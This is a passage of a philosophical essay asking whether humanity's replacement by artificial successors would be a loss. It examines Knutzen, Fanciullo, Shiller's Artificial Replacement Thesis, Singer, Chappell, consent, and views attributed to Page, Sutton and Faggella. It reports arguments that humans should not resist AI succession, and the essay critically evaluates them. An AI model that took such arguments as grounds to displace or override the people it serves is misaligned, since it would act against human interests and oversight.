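Knutzen distinguishes the value of keeping something going from the value of getting closer to a goal. People can make progress in science because it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, but art probably has none. Picasso is supposed to have said, after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, that "we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years". It would be good for people to go on painting, even though nobody can finish art. Unfinished business concerns only projects with goals worth reaching.

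The goals must also give us a reason to keep humanity going. Ending hunger is more urgent than launching another space probe, but it gives us no such reason, because an empty planet has no hungry people. The wish to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might give us one.

Knutzen compares such projects to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners never see the finish, but they share in the win. It does not matter which people carry the baton, so Knutzen calls the value impersonal. Knutzen has later humans in mind and does not discuss non-human successors. Still, if no particular human has to finish the race, it is hard to see why the last runner has to be human. Successors who learned physics from us and carried it further would be finishing our project.

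The question is harder if the visitors completed physics at home long ago. If the goal is for somebody to understand nature, they achieved it before humans started. But the goal may instead be for those who began the project to finish it themselves, and the visitors might prevent that by telling humans the answers. Humans would then have a reason to regret the visitors' arrival even if the visitors let them stay.

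Knutzen considers the worry that such progress has no value apart from the welfare of the people involved. If people across the world held up lights to form a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody would ever see it and nobody enjoyed taking part, the exercise would be pointless. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but answers that science is organised around something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of those who pursue it. Successors would therefore have to care about understanding nature, not just produce results, which fits what the third premise already requires.

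Knutzen accepts that this value has a limit. If humans in Future H completed every such project in the first 3,000 years, unfinished projects would give no reason to regret their disappearance during the next 7,000. And if the successors in S inherited the projects, unfinished projects would not make S worse than Future H at any time.

Bennett himself might not have been satisfied, because in a passage that Crocker quotes, he says he wants there to be animals *descended* from members of his species, rather than animals that fit some general biological or psychological description. But he calls this a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference", and a preference of that kind could not make S worse for everyone.

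Lenman doubts that an earlier end to humanity is impersonally worse, which challenges everyone who thinks that the date of the end matters in itself. Unfinished business suggests one reply, that an ending can come too early if it interrupts something. Utilitarians can also reply that a longer history contains more happy lives. Neither reply counts against Future S, where successors continue the projects and live just as happily. If Lenman is right, there is no impersonal loss for the successors to make up for. His local and personal reasons for wanting others to come after us remain, but successors who read the books and tended the graves could partly satisfy these too.

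| Account | What extinction would take away | Would the successors in Future S make it good? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Nothing beyond the harm of dying out | There is no loss, since the last humans come to no harm |
| Lost happiness | The happiness of future lives | Yes |
| Frick, if capacities matter | Beings who can reason, make art and act morally | Yes |
| Frick, if the lineage matters | Humanity itself | No, though they bring another valuable civilization |
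| Scheffler's attachments | What people love, value and work for | Mostly, if they take up human culture, but not for someone who loves humanity in particular |
| Kaczmarek and Beard | What makes past sacrifices worthwhile | Sometimes, depending on what the sacrifices were for |
| Knutzen | Progress on projects already begun | Yes, if they inherit the projects |
| Lenman | Nothing impersonal, but people to follow and remember us | Partly |
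| Pro-extinction views | Nothing worth keeping overall | There is no loss, but they may prolong the harm |

### Does humanity add anything to welfare?

The clearest reason to rank S below H is that the human lineage has some value of its own. Fanciullo argues against counting any such value in addition to welfare. He thinks the value of humanity's future is more plausibly just the total welfare of the lives in it. If he is right, S is as good as H, because the successors match humans in number and welfare.

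He compares four outcomes:

- In A, people go on being born indefinitely, but all their lives are miserable.
- In B, humanity dies out after the last generation has lived out its life.
- In C, people go on being born indefinitely, with lives that are all barely not worth living.
- In D, they go on being born indefinitely, with lives that are all barely worth living.

Extinction is clearly better than A, and nearly everyone will agree that D is better than extinction. Fanciullo expects Frick, Scheffler and others who add a further value to agree that C is worse than extinction. They all say that future people should flourish, or at least have lives worth living.

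He then turns D into C by changing one life at a time from barely worth living to barely not worth living. At some point, humanity's survival stops being better than extinction. If only welfare counts, that point comes when the bad lives balance the good ones. Anyone who also values humanity's survival itself has to put the point somewhere else and explain why it belongs there.

An example with ten lives illustrates the problem. Suppose each good life is worth 1, each bad life is worth −1, extinction is worth 0, and humanity's survival adds 5.

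| Good lives | Bad lives | Welfare alone | Welfare plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (D) | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | −6 | −1 |
| 0 (C) | 10 | −10 | −5 |

With an added value of 5, survival is better than extinction as long as at least three people have good lives, and with an added value of 3, as long as at least four do. Fanciullo objects that nothing could justify choosing 5 over 3, or any other number.

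Frick might answer that humanity's added value disappears as soon as total welfare falls below zero. The change then comes at almost the same point as if only welfare mattered. But Fanciullo objects that the added value then makes a difference only when total welfare is exactly zero, which is a very small role for something supposed to be so important.

Another answer is that some of these outcomes are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit called this imprecise equality. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal, because one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. The value of humanity's survival and the badness of unhappy lives may be just as hard to compare. Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent but says that there must still be a point at which the outcomes become definitely worse than extinction,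 and that any choice of that point seems arbitrary.

He concedes that the added value might exist even though nobody can say how large it is. He thinks this should make us suspicious of the added value, especially since counting only welfare gives straightforward answers.

I doubt the answers are so straightforward. The calculation assumes that we can measure exactly how good each life is, including where a life stops being worth living. But a single life may contain a happy marriage and a painful illness, and nobody can say exactly how much illness the marriage makes up for. If a lack of precise weights were a reason to doubt that something has value, we would have to doubt the value of the ingredients of welfare too.

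Fanciullo's objection to the vanishing value is also weaker than it looks. Suppose that humanity's survival adds 50 to a future's value whenever total welfare is at least zero, and nothing otherwise. This will hardly ever change whether a human future is better than extinction, because a future with positive welfare was already better. But it can easily change whether a human future is better than one full of successors. If humans would have a total welfare of 100 and the successors 120, the successors' future is better on welfare alone, but adding the 50 makes the human future better, by 150 to 120. Fanciullo compares each future only with extinction, so his series cannot show how much the added value matters when the choice is between humans and successors.

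It is odd for a value of 50 to disappear when one person's life gets slightly worse. Frick and Scheffler could avoid this sudden drop by saying that humanity's added value starts at zero and grows as people's lives go better. This would fit Frick's remark, which Fanciullo quotes, that humanity should survive in a flourishing state and not just "grimly soldier on", and Scheffler's wish that future generations live in conditions that let them flourish. Nobody could say exactly how fast the value should grow, but this difficulty is ordinary when weighing different goods.

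Fanciullo's argument therefore doesn't show that the human lineage has no value of its own. Since H and S have the same positive welfare, even a small value of this kind would make H better. His argument does show that Frick and Scheffler have no precise way to compare that value with the welfare of successors much happier than humans.

### Would it be extinction at all?

Some philosophers would say humanity survives in Future S. According to Finneron-Burns, Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Her own definition requires human bodies, so by that definition humanity ends. For people who care only about welfare or capacities, this disagreement is just about the word "humanity", but those who value the lineage need to know who can belong to it.

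Biology defines human extinction clearly, as the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, but few people would accept that definition in every case. Finneron-Burns notes that *Homo sapiens* might disappear by evolving into another species of *Homo*, and she presumes that most people who study the risks to humanity's survival would see nothing particularly bad in this. Every child would be much like its parents, so nobody could identify the last human or the first successor.

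Uploads are a harder case. If a woman's mind really moves to a computer with her memories and character intact, she has survived, and it would be strange for her children to say that she was still their mother but no longer one of us. If the machine is only a copy, she has died, and the copy's place in the family depends on how it and her children treat each other.

An artificial being with no human past could also be one of us, if belonging depends on taking part in a shared life. A machine with a mind might grow up in a human family, quarrel with its sisters, sing in the choir and sit with its dying grandfather. It would be natural to count it as one of the family. Other such machines could belong in the same way, and a community might slowly come to consist entirely of them without ever having died out and been replaced by another.

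However, newcomers can join a lineage only if some of its members are still alive. A stranger can become part of a family by marriage or adoption, but not by moving into the house after everyone has died, even if he keeps the family's furniture and learns its recipes. The description of Future S doesn't specify whether the successors grow up alongside the last few generations of humans or arrive soon after humans die out and learn everything from the libraries. They could do the same science and make the same art either way, but someone who values the lineage could say it had continued only in the first case.

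## From "no loss" to a reason to replace humanity

Suppose the successors do grow up alongside the last humans and carry on everything worth carrying on. The no-loss conclusion is then about as secure as it can be, but it still gives nobody a reason to replace humanity. If the successors' future would only be as good as humanity's, replacement would bring no gain to outweigh at least the sadness of the last generation and the risk that the successors turn out worse than expected. Anyone who recommends replacement therefore has to show that the successors' future would be better, and that people ought to act on the difference.

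### Shiller's argument

Shiller tries to show both, starting from two assumptions. One is that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity to love. This assumption supplies the third premise, and he only sketches a case for it in a footnote. He suggests there that if engineers can copy what neurons do, they can probably build creatures that act like humans, and that people would then feel considerable pressure to think the creatures also had experiences.

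The other assumption is that designers could fairly easily leave out human vices. Evolution shaped humans for survival, not well-being, so people age, want things they can't have, and treat one another cruelly because of irrelevant differences. Shiller thinks none of this is inevitable in an intelligent being. But his assumption fits badly with one of Barnett's reasons for optimism about machines, that developers train them largely on human data. A machine that picks up human curiosity from that data might also pick up human spite.

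Shiller then needs a principle that requires people to act for the sake of a better future. His Future Beneficence Principle requires people to greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He defends it by comparing it to a more familiar principle, Future Nonmaleficence, which forbids people to benefit themselves when this does far greater harm to future generations, again even if it changes who will exist.

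The words about who will exist address a well-known puzzle. A country's energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or two it changes who is alive. People who suffer from global warming may therefore owe their existence to the policies that caused it. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policies left them worse off. Most people still think it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for profit, and Future Nonmaleficence explains why.

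Someone might accept the duty not to harm the future but deny any duty to benefit it. Shiller doubts that anyone can separate the two. Suppose one policy leads to a population with a welfare of 60 each, and another leads to a different population with a welfare of 80 each. Neither policy raises or lowers any individual's welfare. Choosing the first policy looks like a harm if the second was the default, and like a failure to benefit if the first was. But when the whole future depends on the choice, nothing settles which was the default. Shiller adds that almost every large policy has both good and bad effects on the far future, so if only the bad ones counted, people could hardly do anything.

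One can keep the ban without accepting the duty. Perhaps people owe later generations the means to live decently, such as a stable climate, fertile soil and honest courts. This standard doesn't depend on a default, and it allows benefits to make up for harms. Ruinous warming would violate it, but it doesn't require people to stop having human children just because some other creature's life would be better than decent. However, it would also let people squander something that could have made decent lives excellent, and Shiller could fairly object to that.

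His principle also applies only when the sacrifice for present people is comparatively small. He thinks it could be, because the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company as well as each other. But many people who want children would give up a career or a house to have them, which suggests that going without children would be a large sacrifice for them.

Shiller finds support in Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which says that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life, out of the children they could have. Savulescu had medical choices in mind, such as screening embryos. Shiller argues that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, the same reasoning favours the artificial child, because it makes no moral difference that one is made of silicon and the other came from its parents' bodies.

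The first premise supports him on that last point. But a couple who want to raise a human baby may not regard an artificial creature as their child, whereas a couple who screen embryos still get the child they wanted. Savulescu's principle also covers only a single couple's choice. If every couple followed Shiller's version, humanity would end without anyone having decided that it should. Shiller himself wants a broader principle, on the grounds that the benefits of replacement would continue in every later generation.

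He concludes with the Artificial Replacement Thesis, according to which, once people can design creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, they should engineer humanity's extinction and devote the resources to those creatures. In a footnote he describes a stronger thesis that he finds about as plausible, that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth because wild animals suffer so much. As the footnote shows, the argument has little to do with humans in particular, and it would apply equally to the successors once someone could design creatures that lived better still.

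### The resource argument in numbers

To see how the argument depends on theories about population, suppose a planet has 1,000 units of resources for each generation. Suppose also that each human life has a welfare of 50 and uses 10 units, so the planet supports 100 humans.

| Population | Units per life | Lives | Welfare per life | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
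| Shiller's successors | 2 | 500 | 80 | 40,000 |
| Frugal successors | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Lavish successors | 40 | 25 | 90 | 2,250 |
| Improved humans | 10 | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |

The total view ranks populations by their total welfare, while the average view ranks them by their average welfare, counting only future lives in this example. Both views rank Shiller's successors above ordinary humans. They disagree about the frugal successors, who live only a fifth as well as humans but are so numerous that the total view ranks them above humans. The lavish successors rank first on the average view and last on the total view. Shiller's thesis doesn't support replacing humanity with either group, because it requires successors both to have better lives and to use resources more efficiently.

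The row for improved humans relates to the objection that people could use medicine and genetics to perfect humanity instead of replacing it. Shiller expects that starting afresh would save effort, food and land. He also replies that genes and environment interact in very complex ways, so removing one flaw might cause a bigger problem elsewhere. In 2017, he also thought that engineers were making much faster progress towards artificial intelligence than psychologists were towards curing emotional troubles.

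If the improvements work anyway, improved humans will have lives as good as those of Shiller's successors. The average view then gives no reason to replace them, but the total view still does, because the same resources support five times as many successors. Shiller doesn't commit to any account of why people have duties to future generations, but he can answer this objection only if the improvements fail or if more good lives make the world better.

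A person-affecting view gives a very different result, because the choice can make only the people alive now worse off. If there are 100 of them and each would lose 3 units of welfare by having no human descendants, replacement causes a total loss of 300 units, with no gain to offset it. If the successors' help left each of them 3 units better off, replacement would be an improvement, even if the successors were the frugal kind.

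People could also give future welfare some weight, but less than the welfare of the living. This does little to block replacement in the example. Shiller's successors have 35,000 more units of welfare than ordinary humans in the first generation alone, so future welfare would have to count for less than a hundredth as much as present welfare for the living's loss of 300 units to outweigh the gain. Each further generation adds another 35,000 units, while the living lose the 300 only once.

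Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose conclusion discredits its assumptions. He suggests that they could deny that anyone could create artificial minds or know that they had, claim that humans have some value that nothing could replace, or deny that people owe much to future generations. He thinks the last view is extreme and that few people hold it. It is still tempting because it is the only reply that works against successors like those in the example, who really are conscious and match everything people value. But sceptics can take a less extreme view and say that people owe the future a decent life rather than the best possible one, or that giving up human children is not a small sacrifice.

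### Replaceability

On the total view, the loss of a life is made good when another of equal welfare takes its place. Peter Singer discussed this implication, called replaceability, in *Practical Ethics*, with animals in mind. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that lives pleasantly and hatches another that lives just as pleasantly and would not otherwise have existed. If pleasure is all that counts, nothing is lost. Singer was prepared to accept this for animals that have no sense of themselves as existing over time.

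Singer exempted self-aware beings because they have desires about their own future. A woman who wants to finish her degree and see her son grow up will do neither if someone kills her. A newcomer may satisfy all of her own desires, but the dead woman's desires will remain unsatisfied. In his view, creating and satisfying a new desire does not cancel the wrong of thwarting an existing one.

The exemption protects every self-aware human now alive. It doesn't protect the humans who would be born in Future H 300 years from now, because they have no desires for anyone to thwart. It does give some weight to the desires of living people who want grandchildren or want humanity to last. A follower of Singer who counts desires therefore has a reason to ask people what they want before letting successors replace humanity.

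### Are people containers of value?

Singer also described why the total view troubles people. It seems to treat sentient beings as vessels, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can be poured into another without spilling. Regan makes this complaint about utilitarians, and Shiller's talk of routing resources towards better lives is open to the same complaint.

Scott Wilson (2006) answers in *Respect of Utilitarianism* that pleasures are states of individuals, so anyone who values a pleasure thereby values the individual who has it. This is too quick, because the owner of a racing stable may value speed, which is a feature of his horses, and still send each horse to the slaughterhouse as soon as it slows down.

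Richard Yetter Chappell gives a more careful answer in *Value Receptacles*. He concedes that the complaint applies to some utilitarians, such as those who want as much pleasure as possible and care about Bob only as a container for it. But a utilitarian can instead hold that Bob's pleasure is good because it is good for Bob. If she came to believe that some of his pain was good for him in itself, she would lose her basic reason to relieve it, whereas someone who just wanted less pain in the world would still have a reason to.

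Chappell thinks a more serious complaint remains, and illustrates it with Connie, who has two poison victims and enough antidote for one. Saving either would do equal good, so she feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a deep moral mistake. Her only basic desire is for a larger total, and she treats the two victims as interchangeable ways of getting it. A better utilitarian would want each victim to live, for that victim's own sake, and would feel torn. She would still save more people when she could, but unlike someone who spends $5 to earn $10, she would regret each loss separately.

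Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, quotes an objection from Seth Lazar. Lazar thinks that nobody could be like Connie, because total well-being consists of the well-being of individuals, so a person who values the total for its own sake must also value each individual's well-being for its own sake. An example from *Value Receptacles* suggests otherwise. Someone who would enjoy a massage of either foot equally may want a pleasant massage and have no separate desire about either foot, although the pleasure has to occur in one of them.

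Chappell's answer improves a utilitarian's attitude toward the victims more than it changes her judgments about which acts are right. He adds that death can be bad because it cuts off someone's plans and projects, and that this could outweigh the slight gain from killing a person and creating a marginally happier one. But Shiller's successors are supposed to be much happier and may be more numerous. If the lost happiness and ruined plans of the 100 humans killed in the example came to 7,500 units, the gain of 35,000 would still be larger. A utilitarian of Chappell's kind could mourn every victim and still approve of the killing. Chappell allows that utilitarianism may be wrong about which acts are right. Anyone who thinks the killing would be wrong however large the gain needs to appeal to rights.

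In the comments on Chappell's *Equal vs identical value* (2009), a reader makes a related point, and Chappell agrees. It can matter that experiences belong to people, and are good for them, without mattering which people have which experiences. People would then be replaceable without being mere containers.

The complaint is weaker still when it concerns people who don't exist yet. Nobody can want something for the sake of a particular child who will never be conceived. Chappell suggests that we can still want Bill to have a happy child and want Max to have one, and regret whichever doesn't happen. But he is unsure how we should feel about whether the hundredth child born in 2500 will be a boy or a girl, and indifference may be the only fitting response. He thinks that if distant future people are interchangeable, they are interchangeable on every moral theory. Most of the people missing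 from Future S are as remote as that hundredth child. Anyone who objects that replacement treats them as containers would have to explain why the ordinary turnover of generations doesn't.

### Killing, displacement and dying out

Successors could replace humanity by killing people, by displacing them, or after people had freely stopped having children. Some of these ways would be harder to defend than others, even if the futures that followed were equally good.

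Killing people wrongs them, even if what comes afterwards is good. Displacement is harder to judge. A company might buy a fishing village's boats and harbour one at a time, always at a fair price, until the villagers' children can't afford to live there. Nobody has stolen anything, but the village is gone and the villagers never agreed to that. Successors who were better at every job might similarly acquire most of the land and energy until few humans could afford children. People can object to this because nobody asked them, even if they think the successors' lives are worth as much as their own.

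Shiller accepts only a peaceful process. He would not force extinction on people who don't want it or ask anyone to commit suicide. Artificial children could replace human ones in a single generation, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. Even the quickest version would take a long time, because if everyone stopped having children today, humanity would last another 110 to 120 years, the maximum human lifespan (Trisel 2004). Shiller claims only that replacement would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, not that people are morally obliged to do it. He would not bar anyone from having natural children, and he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say.

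These limits make the proposal much more humane, but they are hard to combine with engineering extinction. Suppose that 99% of about eight billion people decide to have no human children, and the other 1% keep having enough to replace themselves. Humanity then settles at around 80 million people. If the remaining couples raised four children each, the population would double every generation and pass eight billion again after seven. Humanity would die out by free choice only if almost everybody agreed to have no human children and any descendants kept agreeing. If people respect everyone's freedom to have children, the likely result is a smaller humanity living beside its successors.

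Each living person can consent to humanity's replacement only for themselves. Governments make decisions for future citizens when they borrow money or build a reservoir, but they assume there will be citizens to repay the debt or drain the reservoir. A referendum wouldn't help either. A nine-to-one majority may set the tax rate, but most people would deny that it could take away the other tenth's freedom to have children. Future humans can't consent because they don't exist, and for the same reason it is doubtful that anyone wrongs them by never creating them, so the consent that matters is that of living people. A comment on *Alignment and succession* imagines a person who would rather leave an AI behind than have children. That person would be free to do so but couldn't make the choice for the neighbours.

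People must also know what they are agreeing to. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that people who upload their minds would not survive the process. Computers in France and China could each run a copy of the same mind, but nobody can be in two places at once, so a copy isn't the person. The argument is not decisive, because it leaves open what happens when there is only one copy. But if Torres is right, a population that uploaded itself in the hope of living forever would die without having consented to it, even if the machines went on to have a splendid civilization.

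Some reasons to create successors are not reasons to replace anyone. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that artificial beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly by ensuring that lives like ours continue after we die. That is a reason to have artificial offspring in addition to human children. Only a shortage of resources, as in Shiller's argument, would force a choice between the two.

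### The dispute in the technology industry

The best-known quarrel about replacement was between Elon Musk and Larry Page. Musk described it in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Eva Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the jury about a meeting in 2015 at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia and called him a "specieist" for worrying about the risks. Musk said that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Both versions come from Musk or his biographer, and Page might describe his own view differently.

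In a longer copy of the Fox story in the Mammoth Times, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. Musk replied that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that nobody should let it go out. If he was defending consciousness itself, his reply raises a doubt about the third premise that conscious machines would resolve. Musk also reportedly said that he simply liked humanity, which is closer to Williams's loyalty and could not be refuted by any discovery about machines.

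Page's insult assumes the first premise. Torres also attributes a different argument to Page, that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and will almost certainly turn out well if people don't try to stop or enslave it. But a step isn't desirable just because it is natural. Shiller would presumably agree, since he blames natural evolution for most of what is wrong with human life.

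Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), argues mainly that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he bases this on four claims: no government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

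Each step is open to doubt. Rival governments sometimes agree to limit a technology, and the most intelligent people in a country rarely run it. But even if Sutton's prediction is right, that is no reason to welcome the outcome, just as people can predict a flood without welcoming it. Sutton himself says succession could go well or badly. Yet in *The future of AI* he moves directly from calling AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development to saying that people should embrace it with courage and pride. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* also reports his view that humans should not resist AI's rise, and Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying the machines may "displace us from existence".

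In the interview, Sutton also asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". Sidgwick used the same phrase to say that no individual's good counts for more than another's. Sutton uses it to describe four great stages, from dust to stars, then to life on planets, and now to designed beings. Unlike Sidgwick's idea, which helps people compare how well different individuals' lives go, this sequence doesn't show that the later stages are better. Sutton is closer to the argument from impartiality when he warns humans against feeling entitled to a good future because they were here first.

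Patel answered that future humans might be Nazis, and that people would rightly worry about handing power to them even though they were kin. He would rather give AI sound values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to give, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction. If succession will happen whatever people decide, they can choose at most how it happens.

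Guillaume Verdon also appeals to the direction of the universe. He founded effective accelerationism, a movement to advance AI as fast as possible, and he describes it as faith in a cosmic drive towards greater intelligence. His remark that the movement has no allegiance to biology is at least consistent with the first premise, that the material of a body doesn't matter in itself, but it doesn't follow that anyone should serve the drive.

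Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who studies AI, comes closest to the argument from impartiality. He wants advanced AI to become a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a series on the idea. In June 2025 he held a symposium on it in San Francisco, which about 100 guests attended, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

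Faggella held another event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, which the journalist Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness and moral value to a flame, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and produce kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

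The image expresses the second premise well, because nobody cares which torch holds a flame. It also invites the complaint about containers. A flame remains the same fire when it passes from one torch to another, but a woman's consciousness ends with her, and the machine that outlives her has a separate one. Chappell's better utilitarian would say there are as many flames as there are people and regret each one that went out. Faggella could accept this and still prefer a future with more and brighter flames, but he would then need something like Shiller's principle to explain why people should make sacrifices for it. He also requires a worthy successor to surpass all of humanity in capability and moral value, so a merely equal successor would not qualify.

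Not everyone in his circle goes as far as recommending replacement. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human writing, and that on the cosmic level he was "okay with it". The researcher reached this no-loss conclusion by appealing to inheritance as well as to the cosmic view. Frank Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, obscures the distinction between accepting replacement and hoping for it. His article, about people whom the author David A. Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics", describes some of them as fairly content with humanity's replacement.

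Torres makes no such allowance and calls all these views pro-extinctionist. The word fits Shiller, who recommends extinction, but Torres quotes his call to "engineer our extinction" without mentioning that Shiller rules out force. It fits Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, much less well. Torres's evidence is that Altman signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading, which suggests that he wants to live longer, not that he wants everyone else to disappear. Torres also calls the views digital eugenics, comparing them to the views of people who wanted some human groups to dominate others. The comparison is unfair to a proposal that leaves everyone free to have children. It works better as a warning about people who would decide for everyone which kinds of mind deserve the future.

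Samuel asks to whom the successors would be more valuable. She says that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". A utilitarian of Chappell's kind can accept the first claim, since on that view happiness is good because it is good for whoever has it. But conscious successors would be valuable to themselves too. Her remark counts against people who speak as if the universe wanted more intelligence, and it explains why humans may care about their own survival, but it doesn't show that a future with successors would be worse.

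In a podcast with Sean Illing, Samuel also discusses how the movement borrows religious ideas about salvation. That is plausible for Verdon, who calls his own movement a "meta-religion", but Shiller's argument does not rely on a cosmic destiny. Samuel does not want to keep humans exactly as they are, either. She thinks that humanity has always changed itself, and that humanists need a way to decide which changes to accept. A biologist she met in New York wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then to control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make it through, which would leave everyone else with a successor that somebody else had chosen for them.
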